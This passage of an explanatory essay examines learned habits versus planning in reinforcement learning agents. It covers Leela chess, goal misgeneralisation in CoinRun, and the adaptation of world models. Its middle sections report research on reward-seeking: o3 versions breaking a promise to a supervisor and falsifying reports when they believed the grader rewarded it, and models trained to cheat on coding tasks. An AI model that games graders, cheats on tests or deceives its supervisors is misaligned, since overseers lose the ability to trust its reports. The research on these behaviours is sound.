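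The final layer adds almost 600 Elo points, so whatever it does is very useful in ordinary games. Most sacrifices are mistakes, and even good look-ahead sometimes favors one that doesn't work.

Suppose only 20 of every 1,000 tempting sacrifices work, and look-ahead classifies 90% of them correctly. It approves 18 of the 20 good ones, but also 98 of the 980 bad ones, so only 18 of the 116 approved sacrifices, or about 16%, win. A network with no other information about the position would usually be right to reject a sacrifice that its look-ahead approves. On this reading, the forgotten puzzles result from a preference that is right on average but wrong in those positions.

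The network was trained to imitate the search, but on the forgotten puzzles it is more cautious than the search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used in training. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have been the winning move, which the network drops.

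This rules out a cautious target as the explanation, but it is compatible with a sensible preference. The researchers think these positions most likely never occurred in training, so the network applied a tendency learned elsewhere. They also report that layer 13 matches the target better than the final layer in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because they had selected positions where the final layer gets the answer wrong.

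### Why finding a plan is not enough

Researchers often show that a planning mechanism matters by disabling it and watching the probability of the right move fall. That fall doesn't establish that the mechanism decides the action, as the chess results show. Suppose a quiet move scores 0, and a winning sacrifice gets +2 from look-ahead and −3 from caution, for a total of −1. Disabling look-ahead lowers the sacrifice's score to −3 and makes it less likely, but the quiet move has the higher score either way.

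| What contributes to the sacrifice's score | Score | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead and caution | −1 | 27% |
| Caution only | −3 | 5% |
| Look-ahead only | +2 | 88% |

Removing look-ahead cuts the chance of the other move from 27% to 5%, but the quiet move is more likely either way. Predicting the network's choice requires knowing how strong the learned preference and look-ahead each are in that position. The Sokoban experiments, which redirected the agent, provide better evidence on this point.

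The network can choose a bad move even when it has the information to find a better one, just as heavily trained rats could go on pressing a lever even though they had learned what it produced. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances is higher after the correct move than after the one it chose, but its policy does not reliably make that comparison.

### How search corrects the network

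The search makes this comparison. Like plan-until-habit, it looks some way ahead and relies on a quick estimate for the rest. Sandmann and colleagues tested how much search the complete engine needs to find the winning move in the forgotten puzzles, using either the network's usual policy or the policy read after layer 13.

| Positions the network evaluates | Usual policy | Policy from layer 13 |
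|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first result for the usual policy is zero by definition, because the researchers selected puzzles it fails. Even a short search corrects more than half of the failures. But the preference for safe moves also guides the search, so the search spends its first visits on moves the policy rates highly and takes longer to find the sacrifice. A learned response can therefore make planning less efficient as well as override it.

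An agent trained on reward alone may have no such correction. Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela with language models that write out several attempts at a problem and are then trained to reinforce those that reach the right answer. The model's existing tendencies determine which solutions it tries. If the right approach has a 1% chance on each attempt and the model makes eight attempts, it succeeds at least once only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, there is no success to reinforce, so a preference that makes the right approach unlikely can survive training even though every failure goes unrewarded. Researchers have found language models whose middle layers contain a correct answer that later layers override, but it is not yet known whether this happens to solutions the model has worked out step by step, as in mathematics.

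## Whether varied training favours general reasoning over local habits

Leela's network learns one game. Developers of language models usually run reinforcement learning in many environments, an environment being a kind of task with its own way of scoring, such as fixing bugs or solving equations. A model could score well in all of them by learning separate habits for each. It could also learn one strategy that it applies everywhere, such as working out what each task requires, or working out what the grader will accept. (The grader is whatever assigns the reward, such as a program that runs tests on the model's code.)

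High scores don't show whether a model has learned general reasoning or local habits, because very different patterns of thought can earn about the same reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives as examples models that pursue reward or something close to it, models that pursue it only as a means to a further goal, and patchworks of narrower motivations. Redwood Research predicts which patterns will survive training from how much each one leads to behaviour that training reinforces and how likely it was to begin with. Training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere over a patchwork, because it reinforces that goal in more situations.

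### A toy model of the competition

The essay *Physics of RL* expresses this edge in equations. Its main example of a general strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. The same equations could describe other strategies that pay off in many environments. In each environment, the model's expected reward is

$$R = pG + (1-p)L$$

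where $p$ is the probability that the model uses the general strategy, $G$ is the average reward when it does, and $L$ is the average reward when it relies on local habits instead. Training changes all three numbers. The probability $p$ rises as long as $G$ is larger than $L$. Both skills improve with practice, each in proportion to how often the model uses it. Progress in one environment can also carry over to others, which the essay calls transfer.

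A simplified case shows what follows. Suppose general reasoning earns 0.8 in every environment, but the model starts out using it only 1% of the time. In each environment, a local habit starts at 0.4 and climbs steadily to 0.8 over 1,000 rounds of training, and it is useless anywhere else. The tendency to use general reasoning, by contrast, is the same in all environments. With an update like the two-action agent's, each environment raises the log-odds of general reasoning, which is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, by an average of

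$$\alpha\,p(1-p)(G-L)$$

per round. The factor $p$ appears because training can reinforce general reasoning only when the model tries it. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Environments, 1,000 rounds in each | Final share of general reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 10 | 99% |

In a single environment, the local habit becomes as effective as general reasoning before general reasoning has become common, and then neither has an advantage. Each additional environment has its own habit, which also starts untrained, so general reasoning does better there for a while too. All these early gains strengthen the same tendency to reason generally. The jump between four and six environments is abrupt because the more often the model uses a strategy, the more often that strategy is reinforced. Geodesic's *Toy models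 of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics" and focuses on how much the starting point matters.

If general reasoning started at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would need about 50 environments to reach a share of one half, rather than five or six. *Physics of RL* also reports, from simulations with up to 10,000 environments, that a strategy needs more environments the rarer it is at the start. The relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

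The result depends on what transfers between environments. If using general reasoning more in one environment had no effect elsewhere, its share would stay at 1.2% in each, however many there were. Its share would also stay at 1.2% if local habits transferred perfectly, because practice anywhere would improve them everywhere and they would catch up with general reasoning sooner. Training can also favour general reasoning even if it earns no more reward than local habits at the start, provided the model gets better at it quickly enough.

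*Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that practising local habits doesn't improve general reasoning. But a model that works out what the grader rewards still needs local skill to write the code. One commenter argued that if reward-seeking mostly draws on local skills, it may add too little for training to instil it. The essay suggests the opposite, that general reasoning would prevail over local habits more easily if it benefited from improvements in local skill. Which is right probably depends on how much the extra reasoning helps once the model has the local skill.

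Another commenter objected that the essay blurs the difference between looking ahead and treating the grading process as something to influence. A model might tamper with its reward by accident, be reinforced for it and do it more often, without foreseeing the result. This kind of reward-seeking would be a habit even if it were general.

### Measuring what training selects

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers want to replace arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and they checked the framework on several training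 set-ups and models.

The toy example shows how varied training could favour general reasoning even though each environment gets less training. If the model spends all 5,000 rounds in one environment, general reasoning ends at 1.2%, because the habit catches up after 1,000 rounds and the other 4,000 change nothing. General reasoning ends at 16% if the same rounds are spread over five environments, and at 97% if they are spread over ten. The same argument applies to general traits that developers want, such as truthfulness.

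*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In a common form, it is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is how strongly an answer shows a trait, $\bar{z}$ is the average over all answers, and $w$ is how much weight training gives an answer, scaled so that the average weight is 1. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if answers that show the trait more strongly tend to get more weight. The other term, called transmission, measures changes in the trait within the answers.

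Suppose 40 of 100 answers include a certain phrase and 24 of those are correct, while 30 of the other 60 are correct. If training gave weight only to correct answers, the phrase would appear in 24 of 54, or 44%. Its share would rise by 4 points whether the phrase helped the model find the answer or only appeared alongside something that did.

The traits in the experiment were features of the network's activations, and the training used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, the researchers held the trait scores fixed so that only selection could act. A feature's correlation with reward at the start was associated with whether selection increased or reduced it, but not with exactly how much or how fast. The model kept improving at the problems after the features levelled off. The Price equation described the changes accurately, but using it requires the correlations at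 each stage, and these shift as the model learns. An early correlation is therefore a weak basis for predicting where a long run will end.

Varied training might also produce something between one strategy and many. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that alternates between objectives, and distinguishes generalists, policies that depend on the environment, and a constant turnover of strategies. The result depends on how easily a model can tell the environments apart and how much pressure there is to use the same circuitry for all of them. The toy model leaves out both factors. A model that immediately recognises each environment, and has room for a separate habit in each, benefits less from sharing circuitry.

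*Physics of RL* proposes testing such predictions on small purpose-built models, because existing training runs involve too many factors. Researchers could create environments where reasoning about reward gives an advantage, measure how it spreads in each environment separately, and then train on increasingly large sets of them. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should be able to start out rarer and still become dominant when the set is larger.

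### When thinking is worth the delay

A general strategy usually takes time to think through. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask when model-free training would reinforce thinking even though it brings no reward by itself. They give the agent a thought state in addition to the state of its environment. A thought action changes only the thought state. It takes one time step, and rewards count for less the later they arrive.

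They prove that the best possible policy never thinks. If the agent thinks and then acts well, it could do better by acting that way at once. Thinking is useful only to an agent that doesn't yet respond well but would do so in a different thought state. When training improves the policy, it selects a thought action only if

$$\gamma\,V(s,\tau') > Q(s,\tau,a)$$

for every ordinary action $a$. Here $s$ is the state of the environment, $\tau$ is the current thought state and $\tau'$ the one that follows the thought. $V$ and $Q$ are the expected future rewards, and $\gamma$ is the discount for waiting one step. If the best ordinary action is worth 0.5 and the new thought state is worth 0.6, a discount of 0.9 makes thinking worth 0.54, so the agent thinks. If the new thought state were worth only 0.55, thinking would be worth 0.495, and the agent would act at once.

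In one example, an agent in a corridor of ten squares has to reach the right-hand end. It always walks left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to think first, by switching thought states, and then walk right. After four rounds, it walks right without thinking when it is near the goal, but still thinks first when it is far away. After ten, it no longer thinks at all. Walking right without thinking spreads back from the goal by about one square per round, because it helps only once the agent also responds well in the next square.

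The agent stops thinking because it keeps training in the same corridor. With varied training, it would keep meeting tasks it has not yet learned to respond to directly, so thinking would probably stay useful for longer. Hanna and Corrado do not prove this, but it is consistent with their condition.

A further condition applies when the agent has to find rewards by trial and error. Let $p_0$ be the chance of reaching the goal in the current thought state, $p_1$ the chance in the other one, and $p_c$ the chance that the agent has the thought that switches between them. Thinking makes learning easier, by their measure, if $p_c\,p_1 > p_0$. If $p_0$ is 1% and $p_1$ is 30%, an agent that has the switching thought 10% of the time meets the condition, because 10% of 30% is 3%, but an agent that has it 1% of the time does not, because 1% of 30% is only 0.3%.

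Hanna and Corrado argue that language models meet the requirements because pretraining has already given them many abilities that the right text can bring out. They asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, either directly or after a worked line of partial sums. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 96.1% in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and from 0.3% to 28.5% in the model that gained least. However, the researchers supplied correct partial sums, which left the model only one addition to do. The test shows that good thoughts greatly improve these models' accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often the models would produce them unaided.

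Another test of the idea used a 5 × 5 grid. An agent learned by imitation to go to the lower right corner after signal A and to the upper left after signal B, and it could produce both signals itself. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. It learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. An agent with the same pretraining but no access to the signals learned much more slowly. It found that taking a few steps down made it continue towards the lower right, so its own movements could serve as a cue. Agents without pretraining never learned the task.

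This agent solves a new task by using two old habits in the right order. Its thoughts select a response without predicting its outcome, so they are not planning as defined here. Language models that write out their reasoning can do more, such as comparing options. The theory covers both kinds of thinking, and reward for the final answer would reinforce either.

### Whose wishes o3 followed

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for one general strategy, reward-seeking, in a large model. It defines reward-seeking by how far a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. The study tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training.

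To change those beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned the models on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In one set of documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to process a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, a longer way to do the same thing. Another set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same coding tasks. They used documents instead of a sentence in the prompt because a capable model may suspect that such a sentence is a test.

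The measure, which they call the grader gap, is the difference in how often the two copies use a feature:

$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, rival against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, rival for})$$

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of 0.

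The researchers included a rival to the graders because a model told only that graders like list comprehensions might write more of them for other reasons. It might assume that users like them too, or it might use them more just because the documents mentioned them. With a rival, both copies of the model read about both styles, and the only difference is which style the graders prefer and which the rival prefers. The researchers used OpenAI's leadership, the model's users and an invented EU law as rivals. They also tested the choice between single and double quotation marks and between two approaches to handling errors.

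The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late versions. When the researchers set users, leadership and the law against one another, the gaps stayed small and changed much less. So the later versions had not simply become more obedient to any authority mentioned in the documents.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but can't finish the task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

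| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model faces consequences unless it falsifies reports, showed the same pattern. A late version of the model that behaves honestly in an evaluation may therefore be doing so because it predicts that the grader will reward honesty.

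The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers had reason to expect. After Redwood Research trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tasks, the model's average grader gap rose from 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly. Since the documents never mentioned the tricks these models used, a narrow habit such as skipping difficult tests wouldn't explain the increase.

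The o3 versions were trained for different lengths of time. Højmark and colleagues did not vary the number of environments, so the growing gap is consistent with the prediction about variety but does not test it.

### Reasoning about reward or a habit of pleasing graders

The experiment resembles outcome devaluation in rats because the documents change what the grader scores highly after reinforcement learning has ended. If a version of o3 switches to for-loops, it has used the new information without ever earning a reward for them. A fixed habit of writing in one style would not produce that change.

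A broader habit could also explain the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to recall what graders like and do it, without predicting what reward will follow. This is hard to rule out. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, to make a copy of gpt-oss-120b flatter graders, its grader gap was 81 points in one comparison with users' wishes. The measure therefore shows whose wishes control the behaviour, but a trained habit of pleasing that party can score as high as careful reasoning about reward.

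The models' written reasoning provides some further evidence. In one example, a user asks a late version for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. Such examples are hand-picked, however. Across a larger set of transcripts, two of the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases and acted in its favour in 39% to 42%. When a model favoured the grader without writing about it, it may have reasoned without writing the reasoning down, or reacted without reasoning. Redwood Research points out that a model can behave as though it wants reward while most of the reasoning is cached.

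Critics have also questioned where the tendency comes from. Pretraining text is full of exams, marks and pupils who guess what the teacher wants, so a model may start reinforcement learning with a well-developed idea of grading. In the toy model, $p$ would then start well above zero, and reward-seeking could spread without much variety in training. Another concern is that more capable models may recognise the invented documents as false, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

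As with Sokoban, better evidence would come from inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked during training whether an environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect the model's behaviour. To show that the model plans, researchers would also have to show that it compares the rewards it expects from different answers.

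Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment from August 2026. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, where tasks were often faulty and cheating earned rewards. The model then cheated in other graded tasks, but it still refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack. It would help with such requests only if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

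A model might misbehave more when it is being graded because it reasons about reward and has nothing to gain when nobody is grading, or because the sight of a grader triggers a habit. If the grader plainly rewards good behaviour, only the habit should still lead to cheating. In the promise-breaking test, which put o3 in roughly this situation, the late version broke its promise less often than the early version did when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A simple habit of cheating whenever there is a grader therefore does not explain its behaviour.

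## How agents behave when the environment changes

The invented documents that led o3 to keep or break its promise changed what the model believed about reward but not its tasks. An environment can also change in other ways, and a habit that still works after one kind of change may fail after another.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a robot has learned to fetch parcels from the last room on a corridor. If someone repaints the walls, the appearance changes, which affects what the robot observes but not the results or rewards of its actions. If nobody needs the parcels any more, the reward changes, so the same outcome has a different value. If a worn motor makes the robot turn too little, the dynamics change, so the same action leads to a different state. If someone moves the parcels to another room, the available goals change.

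| Change | Habit | Unchecked stored plan | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance: new wall colour | Fails if the old colour was the trigger | Still works | Works if it still recognises where it is |
| Reward: parcels now worthless | Fetches them anyway | Fetches them anyway | Stops once it learns of the change |
| Dynamics: worn motor | Gives its usual response to wherever it ends up | Falls out of step | Compensates once its model includes the wear |
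| Available goals: parcels moved | Follows the strongest trigger | Goes to the old room | Goes to whatever it has learned to value |

A plan that the robot follows without checking its surroundings does best when the walls change colour, because the change can't affect the robot's actions. It does worst when a motor is worn, because after one incomplete turn the robot is facing the wrong way and carries out the rest of the plan from there.

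Planning helps only if the robot's way of judging outcomes fits the new situation. If the robot learned to value the last room rather than the parcels, it will plan an efficient route to that room even when the room is empty.

### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

An agent that does badly after a change may have lost the ability to act sensibly, like the Sokoban network whose routes faded on large boards. Or it may still act sensibly but pursue the wrong goal, like the maze network that walked to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. This second failure, called goal misgeneralisation, can do more harm, because a competent agent can use its abilities to cause very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one mostly causes accidents.

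In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a calculation that compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent is heading for some goal, which need not be the intended one. The second is that the agent is a "device" that always reacts in the same way to a given kind of square in front of it. If the agent earns little reward but the first explanation fits its path better, its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation.

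The researchers tested the calculation on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. When a path led straight to the goal's former position, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a goal-directed agent had produced it. The probability was 7% when the path wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

However, the calculation does not show whether an agent plans. Its devices observe only one square, so a network with many habits covering the whole grid would also count as goal-directed. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from behaviour whether an agent is still competent.

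### A coin and a corridor

Reward can fail to determine which goal an agent learns. For example, an agent might always find a coin and an open corridor on its right and nothing on its left. Like the lamp-and-tone agent, it adds up the weights of cues, but separately for each direction. The coin and corridor weights both start at 0, going right earns a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5.

The first time the agent goes right, the update raises both weights by 0.25. After ten rewarded choices, each weight is 1.13 and the agent goes right 91% of the time. Then someone moves the coin to the left. The coin now adds 1.13 to the score for going left, while the corridor still adds 1.13 to the score for going right, so the agent is equally likely to go either way.

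Other weights would have served equally well in training.

| Weight of coin | Weight of corridor | Chance of going right in training | Chance of following the moved coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 2.26 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 2.26 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

All three agents earn the same reward in training, so other features of the set-up determine which one training produces. For example, if the corridor fills more of the picture and produces a signal twice as strong as the coin's, the corridor's weight grows twice as fast and also counts double when the agent chooses. After ten rewards, this agent follows the moved coin only 12% of the time.

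Training the agent in situations where the coin and the corridor conflict teaches it which one to follow. If the agent with equal weights follows the moved coin and earns a reward, the coin's weight rises by 0.25 and the corridor's falls by 0.25. After ten such rewards, it follows the moved coin 91% of the time. The two weights still add up to 2.26, so the agent behaves as before in the original situation.

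### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

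The trained agent did not ignore the coin completely. An agent that can't see the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers calculated how often such an agent would miss it. The trained agent missed it somewhat less often.

Varying the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, by contrast, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

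An agent can benefit from experience in changed levels even if it gets no information about reward there. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning this way in levels with moved coins and came to pursue the coin.

The agent might have been running to the end to reach the wall there, or it might just have been moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to find out which. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

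But the network's value estimates pointed to a different goal. The training method uses two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them across 950 images. The same rewards had therefore produced an actor that goes right and a critic that assigns high value to reaching the wall. If an engineer added a search guided by this critic, the agent would probably behave differently, stopping at the wall, but it would still be pursuing the wrong goal.

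A change in the environment can also separate features of a goal that always appeared together in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, choosing by colour more often than by shape.

In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it already held.

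None of this requires planning. The agent with two weights misgeneralises without predicting anything, and Langosco and colleagues state that their results don't show that the networks search for ways to reach a goal.

### Making games easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) test agents on easier versions of games the agents have mastered. This rules out difficulty as the reason for a failure, whereas an agent that fails on a harder version may have learned the right thing and just find the new version difficult. An agent that fails on an easier version may have relied on a shortcut, meaning a cue that accompanied the right action in training but wasn't what made it right.

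One example is Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent follows the ball's height, so an agent can do well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In a modified version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This shouldn't make the ball any harder to return, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows the ball's height.

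HackAtari is a collection of more than 200 such changes to Atari games. In one, the cars stand still on a road that the player has to cross. In another, nothing attacks a kangaroo on the way to its joey. HackAtari makes these changes by editing the game's memory while it runs, because the original code is not public.

The tests covered agents trained on the original games with several model-free methods, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA. They also covered object-centric agents, which receive a list of objects and their positions, or a simplified picture of them, instead of the full screen. The agents did not learn further during the tests.

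To measure the change in performance, the researchers subtracted the score of a player that moves at random from the agent's score, because even a random player may score more on an easier game. Suppose the agent scores 1,100 on the original game and the random player scores 100, while on the easier version the agent scores 700 and the random player 300. The agent's advantage has fallen from 1,000 to 400, a drop of 60%.

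They also had 128 people play 15 of the games, with each person playing only one. The participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version for 15 minutes and the modified version for another 15. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, and the rise was very large on 11 of those. Since everyone played the modified version last, extra practice may explain part of the improvement.

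The agents' scores mostly fell. IMPALA, one of the most robust, lost more than half its advantage on 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep learning methods generally lost more. But the drop was not universal:

- IMPALA's average on the modified games was still above the score of expert human players.
- SCoBots, object-centric agents that choose actions with decision trees, lost only about 20% overall and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.
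- People did slightly worse when police cars constantly chased them in Bank Heist, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man when the maze had a new layout. Blüml and colleagues suggest that they were tired or had memorised safe routes. Even so, the agents' scores in Ms. Pac-Man fell much further.

When an agent fails on a simplified game, added difficulty can't be the cause, but the failure doesn't prove that the agent used a shortcut. A network trained only on moving cars may respond badly to parked ones because the picture is unfamiliar. The results for the object-centric agents help to separate these explanations. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, as expected, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores considerably, so unfamiliar pixels can't explain all the failures.

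The comparison with people is also uneven because each agent had played only one game, while the participants had a lifetime of experience with objects and obstacles. The results show how narrow single-game training can be, but they don't carry over directly to models trained on many tasks. They also don't show whether planning would help, because none of these agents was trained with a world model.

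### Whether planners notice a changed reward

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test of planning that resembles outcome devaluation. An agent learns to move around an area with two exits, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The researchers then reduce the better exit's reward to 1. They place the agent close to that exit, behind a one-way passage, so it experiences the new reward many times but nothing else. Finally, they put it back in the middle.

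A good planner should go straight to the exit worth 2, because it has learned that the other exit is now worth less and can still plan a route to either. An agent with cached values has corrected only the values near the changed exit, so from the middle it still heads for that exit.

Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much further training each agent needed, weighting each step by how often the agent still failed. In a small grid, a planner that recalculated all its values needed no further training, while a Q-learning agent, which uses a standard method to learn cached values, needed about 39,500 weighted steps.

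MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and searches it, had the best results on Atari at the time it was tested. On a task that involved driving a weak cart up a hill, it scored 2,240 at its best settings, while a model-free agent scored 7,300 (lower is better). Planning helped, but MuZero still fell well short of an ideal planner on a very simple task.

One possible reason is that a world model can contain old habits. The researchers compared planners whose models predicted the state one, two or five steps ahead.

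| Steps the model predicts at once | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,770 |

A one-step model predicts the result of a single action. A model that predicts the state after two steps also includes an assumption about the second action, learned from the agent's usual behaviour. That assumption becomes outdated when the best route changes. The successor representation fails for the same reason when a large new reward makes a different second action best.

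Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. Oddly, in a small grid, two planners that had only partly learned the change did worse than a model-free agent. The model-free agent kept going to the devalued exit and collected its reward of 1, while the planners mostly moved back and forth between the exits and got no reward.

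Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which use neural networks as world models, on a simulated arm that has to reach one of two targets. Neither adapted when the reward changed. Both keep training their models on samples from a replay buffer of past experience, which still contains many examples of the old reward after the change.

If a share $f$ of the examples of the changed target are old, a model trained on them will predict an average reward of

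$$4f + 1(1-f) = 1 + 3f$$

With equal numbers of old and new examples, the predicted value of the changed target is 2.5, which is still higher than the other target's value of 2. If distance is ignored, the agent switches only when fewer than a third of the examples are old.

After the buffer was emptied, the models learned the new reward correctly. But they forgot the rewards everywhere else, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting, because they were training only on experience from one small area.

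Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) avoided the dilemma in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. When a new experience arrives, their buffer discards the oldest experience from a similar state and keeps the rest. With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed the test. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 for the changed target, compared with about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) found a similar benefit from using separate models for different parts of the environment in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

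The agents therefore failed mostly because they didn't keep their world models up to date, rather than because they chose badly with a correct model.

### When the dynamics change

Outdated experience also causes trouble when actions start to have different effects. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained a simulated walking robot with DreamerV3, a later version of the same method, and then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of its motors. One copy of the agent kept all its old experience. A second discarded most of it but kept its networks, and a third rebuilt the part of its world model that predicts movement. The table gives the average return (total reward per episode).

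| Change and time since then | Keep everything | Discard old experience | Rebuild the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled, first 30,000 frames | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Gravity doubled, next 60,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motors halved, first 30,000 frames | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Motors halved, next 60,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

The copy that kept all its old experience did not recover during the experiment. Discarding old experience worked best, mainly because the agent did not have to relearn its model from scratch. Yang also built a detector for sudden rises in the model's prediction errors, which detected the doubled gravity within 1,000 frames.

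But discarding experience can hurt performance. When gravity rose by only half, the copy that kept everything returned to about 900, roughly its level before the change. The copy that discarded its experience, much of which was still accurate, levelled off at about 716. All the runs started from one trained agent on one task, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other robots.

Agents take longer to adjust to larger changes. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent with a world model needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to a single change in a real model car's dynamics, and about 40,000 to adjust after moving from a simulated car to the real one.

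Planners also adapt more easily when a change makes their old behavior fail than when it opens up a better option. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) compares DreamerV2 with PPO, a model-free method, in small grid worlds. DreamerV2 adapted faster than PPO when a door needed a different key and when harmless lava became harmful. But when harmful lava became safe and opened up a shortcut, DreamerV2 never adapted. This is probably because an agent is bound to notice that a key no longer works, but may never step on lava that its model predicts will end the game.

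### Planning on unseen tasks

These tests let agents keep learning after a change. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested trained agents in an unfamiliar place without more training. It compared a planner with five model-free methods on 23 sets of recorded movements without rewards. The planner learned to predict the effects of actions. At each step, it searched for a sequence of actions that it predicted would bring it close to the goal, then took only the first action.

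The planner did best in mazes whose layouts were not in the training data, and it was the only method to reach the goal in the hardest example shown. It had no such advantage in familiar layouts. The table gives the success rates for travelling between two rooms through a door that never moved.

| Method | Good recordings | Recordings that never pass through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 80% | 34% |
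| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| Other four model-free methods | 86% to 96% | 8% to 26% |

HILP learns how many steps apart two states are and follows a policy that moves in the right direction. This method worked perfectly while the walls stayed in place, but a new layout changes the distances. The planner's model of single steps was more useful in new layouts, because moving one step left has much the same effect in any maze.

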